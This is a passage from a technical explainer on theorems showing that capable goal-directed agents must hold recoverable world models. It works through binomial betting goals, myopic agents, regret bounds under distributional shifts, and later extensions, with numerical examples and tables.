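The robot's best chance of winning either bet depends only on p, n and k. Each press works with probability p, regardless of what happened before. A particular sequence with r successes and n − r failures therefore has probability pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. No two sequences can both occur, so we can add up their probabilities. The number of successes, X, has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

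P(X = r) = (number of sequences with r successes) × pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

The best chance of winning the low bet is P(X ≤ k), and the best chance of winning the high bet is P(X > k).

This calculation assumes that the robot can always return to the faulty machine for another attempt, which is why the environment has to be communicating. From every state, the robot can take the action most likely to bring it one step closer to the machine, and if it ends up somewhere else, it can try again from there. Suppose it has at least a one-in-ten chance of returning to a faulty machine within an hour from anywhere in the building. The chance that it still hasn't returned after 100 hours is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and this keeps shrinking towards zero. The goals have no deadline, so it doesn't matter how long each return takes.

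We also have to show that no policy can beat the binomial probabilities. Richens and colleagues imagine giving the robot an extra action that returns it directly to the faulty machine from anywhere. An extra action can't make the best policy worse. With this one, the robot has no useful decisions left after placing its bet, and it wins with exactly the binomial probability. That probability is therefore also an upper limit for the real robot, which can achieve it by walking back to the machine.

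### A worked example

Suppose the button works 30% of the time, but we don't know this, and we ask about n = 10 attempts. At k = 0, the low bet wins only if the button never works, so an optimal agent takes the high bet. At k = 10, the high bet cannot win, so the agent takes the low bet. As we raise k from 0 to 10, the low bet gets easier to win and the high bet gets harder to win, so an optimal agent switches from high to low exactly once.

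| k | Chance of winning the low bet | Chance of winning the high bet | Optimal agent | Agent with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | high | high |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | high | high |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | high | either |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | low | either |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | low | low |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.047 | low | low |

The optimal agent switches at k = 3, the first threshold at which the low bet is more likely to win. This threshold is the median of the binomial distribution. The median is always within one success of the mean, np, so dividing the switching point by n estimates p to within 1/n. Here the estimate is 3/10, which is the true value, but an optimal agent would switch at 3 for any p between about 0.26 and 0.36. More attempts narrow this range. With n = 100, a switch at 30 would place p between about 0.296 and 0.306.

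An agent with δ = 0.5 needs only half the best achievable chance of winning. At k = 2, the best chance is 0.617 and the low bet wins with probability 0.383, which is more than half of that, so the agent may take either bet. It may also take either bet at k = 3, where the best chance is 0.650 and the high bet wins with probability 0.350. At k = 1 and k = 4, the worse bet has less than half the best chance, so the agent must take the better one. The first low bet may therefore come at k = 2, 3 or 4, and our estimate of p will be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

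Only a fairly poor agent could mislead us here. The low bet at k = 2 has 62% of the best achievable chance, and the high bet at k = 3 has 54%, so any agent with a failure rate δ below 0.38 must switch at k = 3, as an optimal agent does. Even with δ = 0.9, when an agent may settle for a tenth of the best chance, the switch must come between k = 1 and k = 5.

### From the switching point to the error bound

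The general argument follows the same lines. Let F be the chance of at most k successes, so that the low bet wins with probability F and the high bet with probability 1 − F. An agent with failure rate δ can take the low bet only if

F ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − F), and therefore F ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

By the same reasoning, the agent can take the high bet only if 1 − F is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). This threshold is 1/2 for an optimal agent (δ = 0), 1/3 for δ = 0.5 and 1/11 for δ = 0.9.

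Let k\* be the smallest k at which the agent takes the low bet. Since it takes the low bet at k\*, the chance of k\* or fewer successes is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Since it takes the high bet at k\* − 1, the chance of k\* or more successes is also at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). So k\* can't lie far out in either tail of the distribution. For an optimal agent, these two bounds make k\* a median.

To turn this into a distance, Richens and colleagues use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. It holds for any distribution with a finite variance, and limits the chance of a result t or more standard deviations above the mean to 1/(1 + t²). The same limit applies to results below the mean. The number of successes has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). If k\* is t standard deviations above the mean, then

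(1 − δ)/(2 − δ) ≤ 1/(1 + t²), which simplifies to t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The case where k\* is below the mean gives the same result. The switching point is thus within √(np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) successes of np, and dividing by n gives the error of the estimate p̂ = k\*/n:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) ).

Since N = 2n + 1, we can replace n with (N − 1)/2 to get the bound in the theorem. (If N is even, the longest usable bet has depth N − 1, so the published formula is then slightly too optimistic.)

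In the example with δ = 0.5, the bound is √(0.21/5) = 0.205, while the largest possible error is 0.1. The bound is loose because Chebyshev's inequality must hold for every distribution, including ones with much fatter tails than the binomial.

If p is 0 or 1, the bound is zero, so the estimate is exact. When a transition never happens, the high bet is impossible to win at any threshold. Any agent with a failure rate below 1 must therefore take the low bet even at k = 0, so the estimate is 0. But an estimate of 0 doesn't prove that a transition is impossible, because a rare transition may also produce it. With ten attempts, an optimal agent takes the low bet at k = 0 whenever p is below about 0.067.

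The sharper result for small δ comes from replacing the binomial distribution with the normal distribution, which it closely resembles when n is large and p isn't too near 0 or 1. For small δ, the threshold (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) is approximately 1/2 − δ/4, so the switching point must lie in a narrow band around the median that contains a probability of about δ/2. The normal curve is nearly flat there, and moving δ/4 away from the middle in probability means moving about 0.63δ standard deviations. The standard deviation of the fraction of successes is √(p(1 − p)/n), so this part of the error is roughly

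0.63 · δ · √(p(1 − p)/n).

This is the O(δ/√N) term. The O(1/N) term arises because k has to be a whole number and because the normal distribution only approximates the binomial. Richens and colleagues use the Berry–Esseen theorem to bound the error of that approximation.

With n = 1,000 attempts, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the first part of the error is about 0.0009, or roughly one success in 1,000 attempts. The agent has to switch at 299, 300 or 301 successes.

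### Asking the questions

The paper's Algorithm 1 does this for one transition. It gives the agent the either-or goal with k = 1, checks the agent's first action, raises k by one if the agent took the high bet, and stops at the first low bet. To recover the whole model, we repeat this for every combination of starting state, action and next state. We need only the agent's first action each time and never have to let it carry out its plan, so we could test the maintenance robot's model of a machine we have never seen it touch.

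Algorithm 1 differs in two small ways from the proof of the general bound. It starts at k = 1 instead of k = 0, and it returns (k\* − ½)/n instead of k\*/n. Subtracting a half puts the estimate midway between the last high bet and the first low bet, and the sharper result for small δ uses this estimate. But if a transition never happens, the algorithm returns 1/(2n), while the theorem guarantees exactly 0. Starting at k = 0 and returning k\*/n restores the guarantee.

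We can also ask fewer questions by halving the range of k each time, as we did with the ticket prices. This works even for imperfect agents, such as one with δ = 0.5 that might take the low bet at k = 2 and go back to the high bet at k = 3. The proof needs only a high bet at some threshold and a low bet at the next one up, and halving the range always finds such a pair.

The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth N. The number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with N, but the proof uses only a tiny fraction of them. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 transition probabilities. With ten attempts per bet, we need ten thresholds for each probability, k = 0 to k = 9, so we can recover the whole model from an agent that handles these 4,000 goals well enough. As Nayebi notes, the number of goals needed grows only in proportion to the number of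 attempts, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. He also proves a version in which the agent's failure rate only has to be low on average over these goals.

A more serious objection is that the goals are strange. No one would ask a robot for at most 3 successes in 10 attempts, and each such goal combines hundreds of sequences. Cifuentes shows that simpler goals are enough, each consisting of just two sequences joined by "or". For example, the robot can bet either that the button will work on the first press or that it will fail r times in a row. With p = 0.3, the chance that it works on the first press is 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.343, and the chance of four is 0.240. An optimal robot therefore bets on the failures when r = 3 and on the success when r = 4. These two choices show that p is between about 0.28 and 0.32, a narrower range than we got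 from bets on ten attempts.

We can improve the estimate further by comparing longer runs of successes with longer runs of failures. Richens and colleagues had described a similar procedure, which they said was easier to implement than Algorithm 1 but had weaker guarantees. Cifuentes proves that for runs of up to n attempts, the error can shrink as fast as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the general bound. Goals such as "get it right first time, or fail four times in a row" are still unusual, but it's much easier to believe a capable agent could handle them.

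The agent must accept goals in this form. Richens and colleagues point out that several recent agents can pursue new goals written in linear temporal logic without retraining, and they suggest trying the recovery procedure on these agents.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Even with one attempt (n = 1 and k = 0), an optimal agent's choice reveals whether p is above or below one half, because the low bet is that the button will fail and the high bet is that it will work. This takes a goal of depth 3, because the agent has to place the bet, press the button and see what happens.

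A myopic agent's goals all concern the state immediately after its first action, such as "have the machine running at the next step" or "have the machine either running or switched off at the next step." For any set of acceptable next states, an optimal myopic agent takes the action most likely to lead into that set. According to Theorem 2 of the paper, its policy need not reveal any transition probability even approximately, although the agent chooses well for every starting state and every possible set. Richens and colleagues conclude that myopic agents don't need to learn world models.

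The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects. In such an environment, all actions are equally likely to achieve any given goal, so any policy for these goals is optimal, whatever the shared effects are. In one such environment, the machine is running at the next step with probability 0.01 whatever the robot does, and in another, it is running with probability 0.99. The same policy is optimal in both, so we can't use it to rule out either probability. The same is true for every other transition.

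This proof relies on ties. If the agent's actions make no difference, it has no reason to prefer one to another, so its choices reveal nothing. Our own check, which is not in the paper, shows that we could learn no more even if we knew that the agent chose each action because it was strictly better than the others.

Take the true environment and blend it with one in which all actions have the same effects. At each step, the true transition probabilities apply with probability λ, and the shared ones apply otherwise:

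new probability = λ × (true probability) + (1 − λ) × (shared probability).

For any set of acceptable next states, the shared part adds the same amount to every action's chance of success. If one action was better than another by some margin, it is still better, by λ times that margin, so the same policy is optimal in the blended environment. Any transition that was possible before is still possible, so the agent can still get from any state to any other. But if λ is small, the new transition probabilities are close to the shared ones, which we can choose freely.

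For example, suppose the robot can either press the reset button, which works with probability 0.3, or replace a fuse, which works with probability 0.6. If we set λ = 0.1 and make the shared probability of a running machine 0.9, the button works with probability 0.03 + 0.81 = 0.84 and the fuse with probability 0.06 + 0.81 = 0.87. If we make the shared probability 0.1 instead, these probabilities become 0.12 and 0.15. The robot should replace the fuse in all three environments, so we can't infer from its choice whether the button works 12%, 30% or 84% of the time.

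We can learn from a myopic agent's policy which action is most likely to produce each result, but its goals only make it compare different actions as ways of achieving the same result. The bets make the agent compare success and failure of the same action, and this comparison depends on how likely the action is to succeed. An optimal robot betting on ten presses of the button would switch at 1 in the environment where the button works 12% of the time, at 3 where it works 30% of the time, and at 9 where it works 84% of the time.

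## How accurate the recovered model is

The switching points in the last two sections came mostly from optimal agents. When an agent makes mistakes, the recovered model is only approximate, and both papers prove a bound on its error. The bound in the shift theorem shrinks about as fast as any such bound could, but the general bound in the goal theorem is much too loose.

### An agent with some regret

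The agent guesses Y after someone has forced X to be 0, which makes the chance of Y = 0 equal to 0.7. We then mix this shift with a second one that forces Y to be 1. If the first shift has weight q, guessing 1 is worth 1 − 1.4q more than guessing 0, so an optimal agent switches from guessing 1 to guessing 0 at q of about 0.714.

Suppose instead that the agent's regret can be as high as δ = 0.05. The agent may then make either guess whenever the two payoffs differ by 0.05 or less, which happens for q between 0.95/1.4 = 0.679 and 1.05/1.4 = 0.75. It must guess 1 below this range and 0 above it, but within the range it may switch back and forth. The procedure draws values of q at random and takes the fraction on which the agent guesses 1. That fraction lies between 0.679 and 0.75 however the agent guesses within the range, so the formula p = 1/(2q) gives a probability between 0.667 and 0.737.

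Richens and Everitt prove that in general the switch lies between

q\*(1 − δ/Δ) and q\*(1 + δ/Δ),

where q\* is the optimal agent's switching point and Δ is the known difference in utility between the two decisions in the state we force. Here Δ = 1, so the switch can move by 5%. If the two decisions differed by only 0.1 in that state, the same regret could move the switch by 50%. It therefore pays to force a state in which the decisions differ as much as possible, and we can find one from the payoff formula.

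For small δ, the error in Q, the average payoff difference we want to find, is about δ/q\*. In the example, this is 0.05/0.714 ≈ 0.07. The error in p is half as large, about 0.035, as we saw earlier.

Theorem 2 of the 2024 paper extends this to the whole model. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, we can recover every probability in the tables with an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

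### Errors further back and missing arrows

The errors get larger as we work back from the payoff. With δ = 0.05, our three switching points give these ranges:

| Chance of Y = 0 | True value | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|
| when we force X to be 0 | 0.7 | 0.667 to 0.737 |
| when we force X to be 1 | 0.2 | 0.158 to 0.238 |
| when no one interferes | 0.4 | 0.368 to 0.429 |

With the true values, the chance that X = 0 is (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.7 − 0.2) = 0.4. Together, the three errors can make the result as low as 0.26 or as high as 0.53.

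Here we divide by about 0.5. If forcing X changed the chance of Y = 0 only from 0.7 to 0.6, we would divide by about 0.1, and an agent with a regret of 0.05 could leave us with no idea how often X is 0. In almost every environment, the error shrinks in proportion to δ once δ is small enough, but how small δ must be, and how large the error is for a given δ, depend on the environment. No single constant works for all environments, because some are very close to the exceptions that the theorem's "almost all" excludes.

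Mistakes also make it harder to find the arrows. With an imperfect agent, our estimates for the two settings of X could differ even if X had no effect on Y. Richens and Everitt therefore calculate a range that is certain to contain the true value of each probability, and draw an arrow only if the ranges for two settings of X don't overlap. In our example, the true value is always within 5% of the estimate, so an estimate of 0.667 gives a range of 0.633 to 0.7.

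This rule never adds a false arrow, as long as we draw enough values of q to find each switching point accurately. If X has no effect on Y, both ranges contain the same true value, so they overlap.

But the rule can miss an arrow. Suppose the chance of Y = 0 is 0.7 when X is 0 and 0.6 when X is 1. The agent's mistakes could give us estimates of 0.667 and 0.632. The ranges, 0.633 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.663, then overlap, so we leave the arrow out. With δ = 0.05, we could miss any X that lowers the chance of Y = 0 from 0.7 by less than about 0.13. This limit is roughly proportional to δ, so the effects we might miss get weaker as the agent improves.

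### A test on random environments

Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 environments, each with two binary variables that the agent could not observe. They drew the direction of the arrow between the variables, the probabilities and the payoffs at random. They stated the agent's regret bound as a fraction of the difference between the two decisions' expected payoffs before any shift.

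With a regret bound of 30%, the procedure found the correct graph in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing the direction of the arrow. The errors appeared to grow less than proportionally with regret. This is compatible with the theorem, which establishes proportional growth only for small regret. At high regret the errors have to level off, because even a random guess has limited error.

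However, the simulated agent chose at random between the two decisions whenever the worse one was within the regret bound. In our example, an agent that tossed a coin for every q between 0.679 and 0.75 would guess 1 on 71.4% of the draws, the same share as an optimal agent. Such random mistakes cancel out as long as the band doesn't extend past q = 1. A real agent might consistently overestimate the chance of Y = 0, and then its mistakes would all push the estimate in the same direction. The 90% figure is therefore encouraging for agents that err at random, but it is weaker evidence about agents with a consistent bias.

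### Why the error cannot shrink faster

The following argument, which is our own, shows that no procedure can make the error shrink with the square of δ.

Suppose two environments are identical to our example except that the chance of Y = 0 when we force X to be 0 is 0.675 in one and 0.725 in the other. An agent that would be optimal if the chance were 0.7 follows the same policies in both.

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so changing this probability by 0.025 changes the expected payoff of any policy by at most 0.025. At worst, the agent's policy is worth 0.025 less than it would be if the probability were 0.7, and some other policy is worth 0.025 more. The agent's regret is therefore at most 0.05 in both environments, under every shift.

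Any recovery procedure gets the same answers from the agent in both environments, so it returns the same estimate. That estimate must be wrong by at least 0.025 in one of them. The procedure of Richens and Everitt is wrong by at most 0.037 in our example, so no procedure could do much better.

The same argument works for any small ε in place of 0.025. An error of ε can always go undetected when the regret is 2ε, so the worst-case error cannot shrink faster than in proportion to the regret. This also follows from Richens and Everitt's converse result that a slightly wrong model still yields policies with only slight regret, since we then can't detect the model's error from the agent's choices.

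### Slack in the goal theorem's bound

In the goal theorem, the error after n attempts is at most √(p(1 − p)/(n(1 − δ))). Suppose the reset button works 30% of the time and we ask the robot to bet on n = 50 presses. With δ = 0.5, this general bound is 0.092, but an exact calculation gives a tighter one. The robot can take a bet only if its chance of winning is at least a third, so by the binomial distribution it must switch bets at 14, 15 or 16 successes. The estimate is therefore wrong by at most 0.02.

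| Failure rate δ | Where the switch can fall | Largest possible error | Error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 14 to 16 | 0.02 | 0.092 |
| 0.9 | 11 to 19 | 0.08 | 0.205 |
| 0.99 | 8 to 23 | 0.16 | 0.648 |

In the last row, the robot needs to achieve only a hundredth of the best possible chance, and the bound is useless because it doesn't rule out a button that never works. The switching point still shows that the button works roughly a third of the time.

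The bound is loose because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, as it was with ten attempts. When δ = 0.5, at least a third of the probability must lie at or beyond the switch, which limits how far the switch can be from the mean. Under Chebyshev's inequality, a third of the probability can lie 1.41 or more standard deviations above the mean, which is 4.6 successes here. But the binomial distribution is close to normal, and a third of a normal distribution lies only 0.43 or more standard deviations above the mean, or 1.4 successes.

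For agents with high failure rates, we can get a much better bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to repeated independent trials. By our own calculation, it limits the error to

√( ln((2 − δ)/(1 − δ)) / (2n) ).

To be sure of finding p = 0.3 to within 0.05 from an agent with δ = 0.99, we would need 8,400 attempts under the published bound, but only about 920 under this one. This strengthens Richens and colleagues' point that even an agent with a very high failure rate must have learned an accurate model if that rate holds for deep enough goals.

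### Rare transitions

The bound is on the absolute error, which can be small and still exceed the probability we want to estimate. Suppose one press in a hundred sets the machine on fire. With 50 attempts and an optimal robot, the bound is 0.014, which is larger than the true probability of 0.01.

This weakness would remain even without Chebyshev's inequality. If we ask about 50 presses, an optimal robot bets on no fires whenever the chance of fire per press is below about 1.4%. A robot that knew nothing about fires would make the same bet. With δ = 0.5, a robot can bet on no fires when the chance per press is as high as 2.2%, and with δ = 0.9, as high as 4.7%.

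Asking about more attempts would expose the robot's ignorance of the fire risk. At 69 attempts, at least one fire becomes more likely than not, so an optimal robot has to bet on it. A robot with δ = 0.9 doesn't have to until 239 attempts. If the chance of fire were one in 10,000, even an optimal robot could ignore it until we asked about roughly 6,900 attempts. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with shorter horizons or higher failure rates need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions. Such an agent may well know about the rare ones, but it doesn't need to for these bets.

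### Bets on long runs

In their experiment, Richens and colleagues used Algorithm 2, their simpler procedure based on runs of successes and failures.

The robot first bets on a single press of the button. With p = 0.3, an optimal robot bets on failure, so we know that p is below a half. We then ask it to choose between 50 failures in a row and k successes in a row, and increase k until it chooses the failures. The chance of 50 failures is 0.7⁵⁰, or about 1.8 in 100 million. The chance of 14 successes is 4.8 in 100 million, and the chance of 15 is 1.4 in 100 million, so the robot switches at k = 15. We estimate p from the halfway point, k = 14.5, by solving p¹⁴·⁵ = (1 − p)⁵⁰, which gives p = 0.297.

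These goals are simple to write down, but even the best possible robot would almost never achieve them. With 300 attempts, its chance of success is less than 1 in 10⁴⁶. That is too small to measure by watching a robot try, so we have to calculate its failure rate from transition probabilities we already know, as one can in a simulation.

The failure rate on these goals is also very sensitive to errors in the robot's model. Suppose the robot believes that the button works 35% of the time, instead of 30%. It will then bet on 20 successes in a row rather than 50 failures in a row. The chance of 20 successes in a row is actually 3.5 in 100 billion, about 0.2% of the chance of 50 failures in a row, so the robot's failure rate for this goal is 0.998. On the bets about the number of successes in 50 presses, the same mistaken belief never gives it a failure rate above 0.54.

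Because mistakes are so damaging, a robot with a limited failure rate has little freedom in these bets. With δ = 0.5, it must switch at k = 15 or 16, and our estimate is 0.297 or 0.307. The largest error is 0.007, compared with 0.02 for bets on the number of successes at the same depth.

The goal theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth N, so we can ask about whichever goals reveal the most. To find out how accurate a model this competence requires, we would need a lower bound on the model's error, based on how far apart two environments can be while the same policy still does well at every goal of depth N in both. Our argument for the shift theorem doesn't carry over directly, because a small difference in one transition probability can greatly change the failure rate for some goals. Richens and colleagues give no such lower bound, and their only result in this direction is the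 one about myopic agents. Nayebi's theorem, which we discuss below, also gives only an upper bound on the error.

### Recovering the models of trained agents

For their experiment, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most 5 next states from any state. They gave each agent between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience with random actions. The agent estimated the transition probabilities from this experience and planned with them. They used ten agents for each amount of experience.

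These agents had a world model because the researchers had built them that way. The experiment therefore tests whether we can recover a model from an agent's choices, and it is no evidence that a model emerges in agents built without one. Algorithm 2 had access only to the agents' choices, and the researchers compared its estimates with the true transition probabilities. The mean errors included these:

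| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

The mean error fell from 0.171 to 0.031 across the whole range. Most of this improvement came from giving the agents more experience. Asking about deeper goals also helped, particularly with the better-trained agents, but made almost no difference past a depth of about 100.

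The recovered model contains errors because the agent's own model is wrong about the environment and because Algorithm 2 doesn't recover the agent's model perfectly. Deeper goals reduce only the second error, so the figures in the last row are probably close to the errors in the agents' own models. These figures fall by a factor of 5 when experience increases 20-fold. If an agent estimates probabilities by counting how often things happen, its error should fall by the square root of the increase in experience, or a factor of about 4.5 here.

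Richens and colleagues also measured the greatest goal depth at which each agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04. The mean error fell with the square root of this depth, as in the theorem's general bound. But the theorem's assumption did not hold, because the agents had a failure rate of 1 on some goals at every depth and amount of experience. The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about them. The robot that believed a probability was 35% when it was 30% shows how this can happen. It fails almost completely on one of its bets, although its model is wrong by only 0.05.

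Nayebi's theorem, which concerns bets on the number of successes, helps to explain why a low average failure rate may be enough. If the better side of a bet wins at least 75% of the time, an agent that takes the worse side has a failure rate of at least two thirds. An agent whose average failure rate over all the bets is 0.04 can therefore make this mistake in at most 6% of them. It can make more mistakes when the odds are closer, but only a small proportion of the thresholds have close odds when n is large. We estimate p from the number of thresholds at which the agent takes the high bet, so each mistake moves the estimate by only 1/n.

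With the dividing line at 75%, Nayebi's bound on the average error is

1.73/√n + 1.5 × (average failure rate) + a term of order 1/n.

Asking about more attempts shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one. A simple example of our own shows that this is unavoidable. Suppose an agent bets perfectly on 96% of the transitions. The other 4% always happen, but the agent bets as if they never do. Its average failure rate and the recovered model's average error are both about 0.04, however large n is.

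The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the experiment, which used bets on long runs. But the reasoning is similar, because the loss from choosing the wrong bet is also small only near the switching point.

### What a single reward reveals

Many reinforcement learning agents maximise a single reward and don't accept other goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (first posted as *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*), Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much information such an agent's policy gives about its environment. They measure this in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

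The environment is again a controlled Markov process, and the agent gets a reward at each step that depends on the state. Its policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. We know the reward and that the policy is optimal, but at first we know nothing about the transition probabilities and consider every possible set of them equally likely. On learning the policy, we gain exactly

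(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

bits of information about the environment.

The proof first shows that exactly one policy is optimal in almost every environment. It then shows that every policy is optimal in an equally large share of the possible environments. For example, suppose a machine can be faulty or running, and a robot can press a button or wait in either state. The robot earns a reward whenever the machine is running. If we take all the environments in which the best policy is to press when the machine is faulty and wait when it is running, and swap the effects of pressing and waiting on a faulty machine, we get all the environments in which it is best to wait in both states. Swapping doesn't change the volume of the set, so the two policies are optimal in equal shares of the environments.

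This example has four policies, each optimal in a quarter of the environments. Learning which one is optimal gives two bits of information, because it rules out the other three quarters.

For an environment like the one in the experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy reveals 46.4 bits of information. Writing the policy down takes the same number of bits, so no policy of this kind could reveal more. The full model contains 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy reveals only about one bit for every 41 of them.

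Every reward that differs between at least two states reveals the same number of bits about the environment, though the facts revealed may differ. The number is also the same whether the agent maximises its average reward, its total over a fixed number of steps, or a total that gives less weight to later rewards. If there is only one step, the agent must have some chance of starting in each state for this to hold.

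The 46.4 bits concern how the actions compare with one another, and they need not constrain any particular transition probability. As with the myopic agents, we can start from an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Any policy then becomes strictly the best if we make its chosen action in each state slightly more likely than the others to lead somewhere valuable. The same policy is therefore compatible with a probability of 0.01 or 0.99 for any given transition.

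Harwood and colleagues prove this only for optimal agents. They leave open how much we could learn from a policy that earns slightly less than the maximum reward, and whether similar results hold for policies that use memory or choose actions at random.

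## Relaxing the assumptions: consequential actions, hidden states and random policies

Most real agents change the world they act in, see only part of it, and sometimes choose at random. The shift theorem doesn't apply if the agent's decision changes the variables its payoff depends on. The goal theorem doesn't apply if the agent can't see the current state or chooses its actions at random. Papers from 2025 and 2026 address each of these cases, but their results usually require extra assumptions or recover less of the world model.

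### Decisions that change the environment

Suppose a radio station announces every morning whether a certain road will be jammed, and earns a point if it is right. The task is mediated because the announcement affects the traffic: some listeners change their route when they hear it.

In the original proof, the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, so we can use a switching point to learn about one unknown distribution. Here the traffic has one distribution after the announcement "jammed" and another after "clear". We see only which announcement the station prefers, and that depends on both distributions.

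An example of our own shows how much this can hide. Consider three roads:

| Road | Chance of a jam after "jammed" | Chance of a jam after "clear" | Effect of predicting a jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | prevents jams |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | none |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | causes jams |

On road A, "jammed" is right 50% of the time and "clear" 20% of the time. The figures are 65% and 35% on road B, and 70% and 40% on road C, so "jammed" is right 30 percentage points more often on every road. If we force the road to be clear on some days, or swap jams and clear roads, this difference changes by the same amount on all three roads. The same policy is therefore optimal on all of them under every mixture of local interventions, so the station can adapt perfectly without knowing whether its announcements cause jams or prevent them.

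Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the shift theorem to mediated tasks. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), describes their algorithm, LearnCID, and avoids the problem by assuming that we already know which variables the decision affects directly, what else affects those variables, and their probability tables. If the agent is optimal under every mixture of local interventions, its policies then determine the other arrows and tables.

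Some of the remaining variables lie further along the chain. Suppose the station predicts the air quality instead, and we want to know whether traffic affects it. If we force the road to be jammed, the announcement can no longer change the traffic, so it can't change the air. The task is now unmediated and the old method works. Ceriscioli and Mohan calculate an example with this structure. In our terms, the chance of bad air is 0.7 when we force a jam and 0.1 when we force the road to be clear, so traffic affects the air.

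Other variables act on the traffic from outside, and for these we need the known table. Suppose the chance of a jam is

- 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in dry weather after "jammed";
- 0.9 in rain and 0.4 in dry weather after "clear".

The station doesn't see the weather, and we want to know how often it rains. If the true figure is 60% of days, "jammed" is right 56% of the time and "clear" 30% of the time. We mix in a shift that keeps the road clear, and the station switches at q = 1/1.26 = 0.794. The average advantage of "clear" over "jammed" is therefore 1 − 1/0.794 = −0.26. From the table, this advantage is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 in rain and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in dry weather. The formula from the original proof then gives the chance of rain as

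(−0.26 − 0.4)/(−0.7 − 0.4) = 0.6.

LearnCID works back from the payoff like this, skipping the variables that the decision affects directly. It can also use other causal knowledge. With ten binary variables, finding the direct causes of one of them normally requires trying all 512 settings of the other nine. If we already know its only two direct causes, four settings are enough to fill in its conditional probability table.

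The algorithm also requires that no single decision is best for every setting of the variables that directly affect the payoff. This rules out the example Ceriscioli and Mohan use to introduce mediation, a sprinkler controller that is rewarded if the grass is wet and penalized for using water. Once the grass is fixed as wet or dry, leaving the sprinkler off is always at least as good as turning it on. Forcing the state of the grass therefore can't make the controller turn the sprinkler on, although its best policy depends on the chance of rain. Forcing dry weather would work, but the algorithm as described forces only the variables that directly affect the payoff.

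The extension covers far more tasks than the original theorem, but we have to know the immediate effects of the agent's actions in advance. This is a considerable limitation, because for a robot those effects are a large part of what a world model should contain. An agent can sometimes do without knowing them, as the three roads example shows, so the requirement isn't just a weakness of the proof.

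The algorithm also needs an optimal agent. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) lists agents with limited performance among the settings still to be worked out. The algorithm is slow too, since the bound on the number of questions grows about 4,000-fold when we go from 10 binary variables to 20. In an AIhub interview, *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli says that the algorithm mainly serves a theoretical purpose and has no scalable version yet.

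### Several agents, several steps and unknown shifts

If several agents share an environment, we can recover the causal model from the choices of just one of them, provided that agent can adapt. Ceriscioli and Mohan treat every other agent's decision as an ordinary variable, whose causes are what that agent observes and whose probability table is its policy. This works if the other agents keep their policies fixed and respond to what they observe. We can then use the model to calculate good policies for them. Ceriscioli suggests in the AIhub interview that we might use this to pass knowledge from a rover to a drone working in the same place.

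The same method handles tasks with many steps. We take two successive steps, treat the decision at the earlier one as an ordinary variable, and query the agent about the later one. This gives us the arrows within a step and from one step to the next, and therefore the transition probabilities. We still need to know a decision's effects within its own step, but not its effects on the next step. The procedure uses only the reward at the later step, so it works even with a short-sighted agent. In the goal theorem, an agent that looked one step ahead could reveal nothing about these probabilities. The results differ because the agent here has to do well after every shift, not just in one environment.

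Two steps are enough only if the environment's rules stay the same. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a farm where rain already soaks the soil during the wet season. Two days in that season would suggest that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture, which is false in the dry season.

In all these results, the agent knows which shift has occurred. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that has to infer the shift. It starts with a causal model and keeps a joint probability distribution over the current state and the shifts that may have occurred, which it updates as it observes the environment. The paper proves that the value of the best plan is still a piecewise linear and convex function of these probabilities, the property that standard planning methods rely on. This shows how an agent with a causal model can cope with unknown shifts,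 but it doesn't prove that an agent needs such a model.

### Agents that choose at random

In the goal theorem, we infer from the agent's first action which bet it prefers. This fails if the agent chooses that action by tossing a coin. Its chance of winning any bet is then at least half the best achievable chance, so its failure rate is never above 0.5, even though it knows nothing about the environment. By contrast, a deterministic agent with a failure rate of 0.99 still revealed roughly how often the reset button works.

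Cifuentes proves a version of the theorem for random policies with a failure rate δ below one half. Instead of looking for a switch, we look for the threshold at which the agent starts to favour the low bet, meaning that it takes that bet more than half the time. Suppose the better bet wins with probability F, but the agent takes it no more than half the time. Its overall chance of winning is then at most one half. It must also be at least (1 − δ)F, so

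F ≤ 1/(2(1 − δ)).

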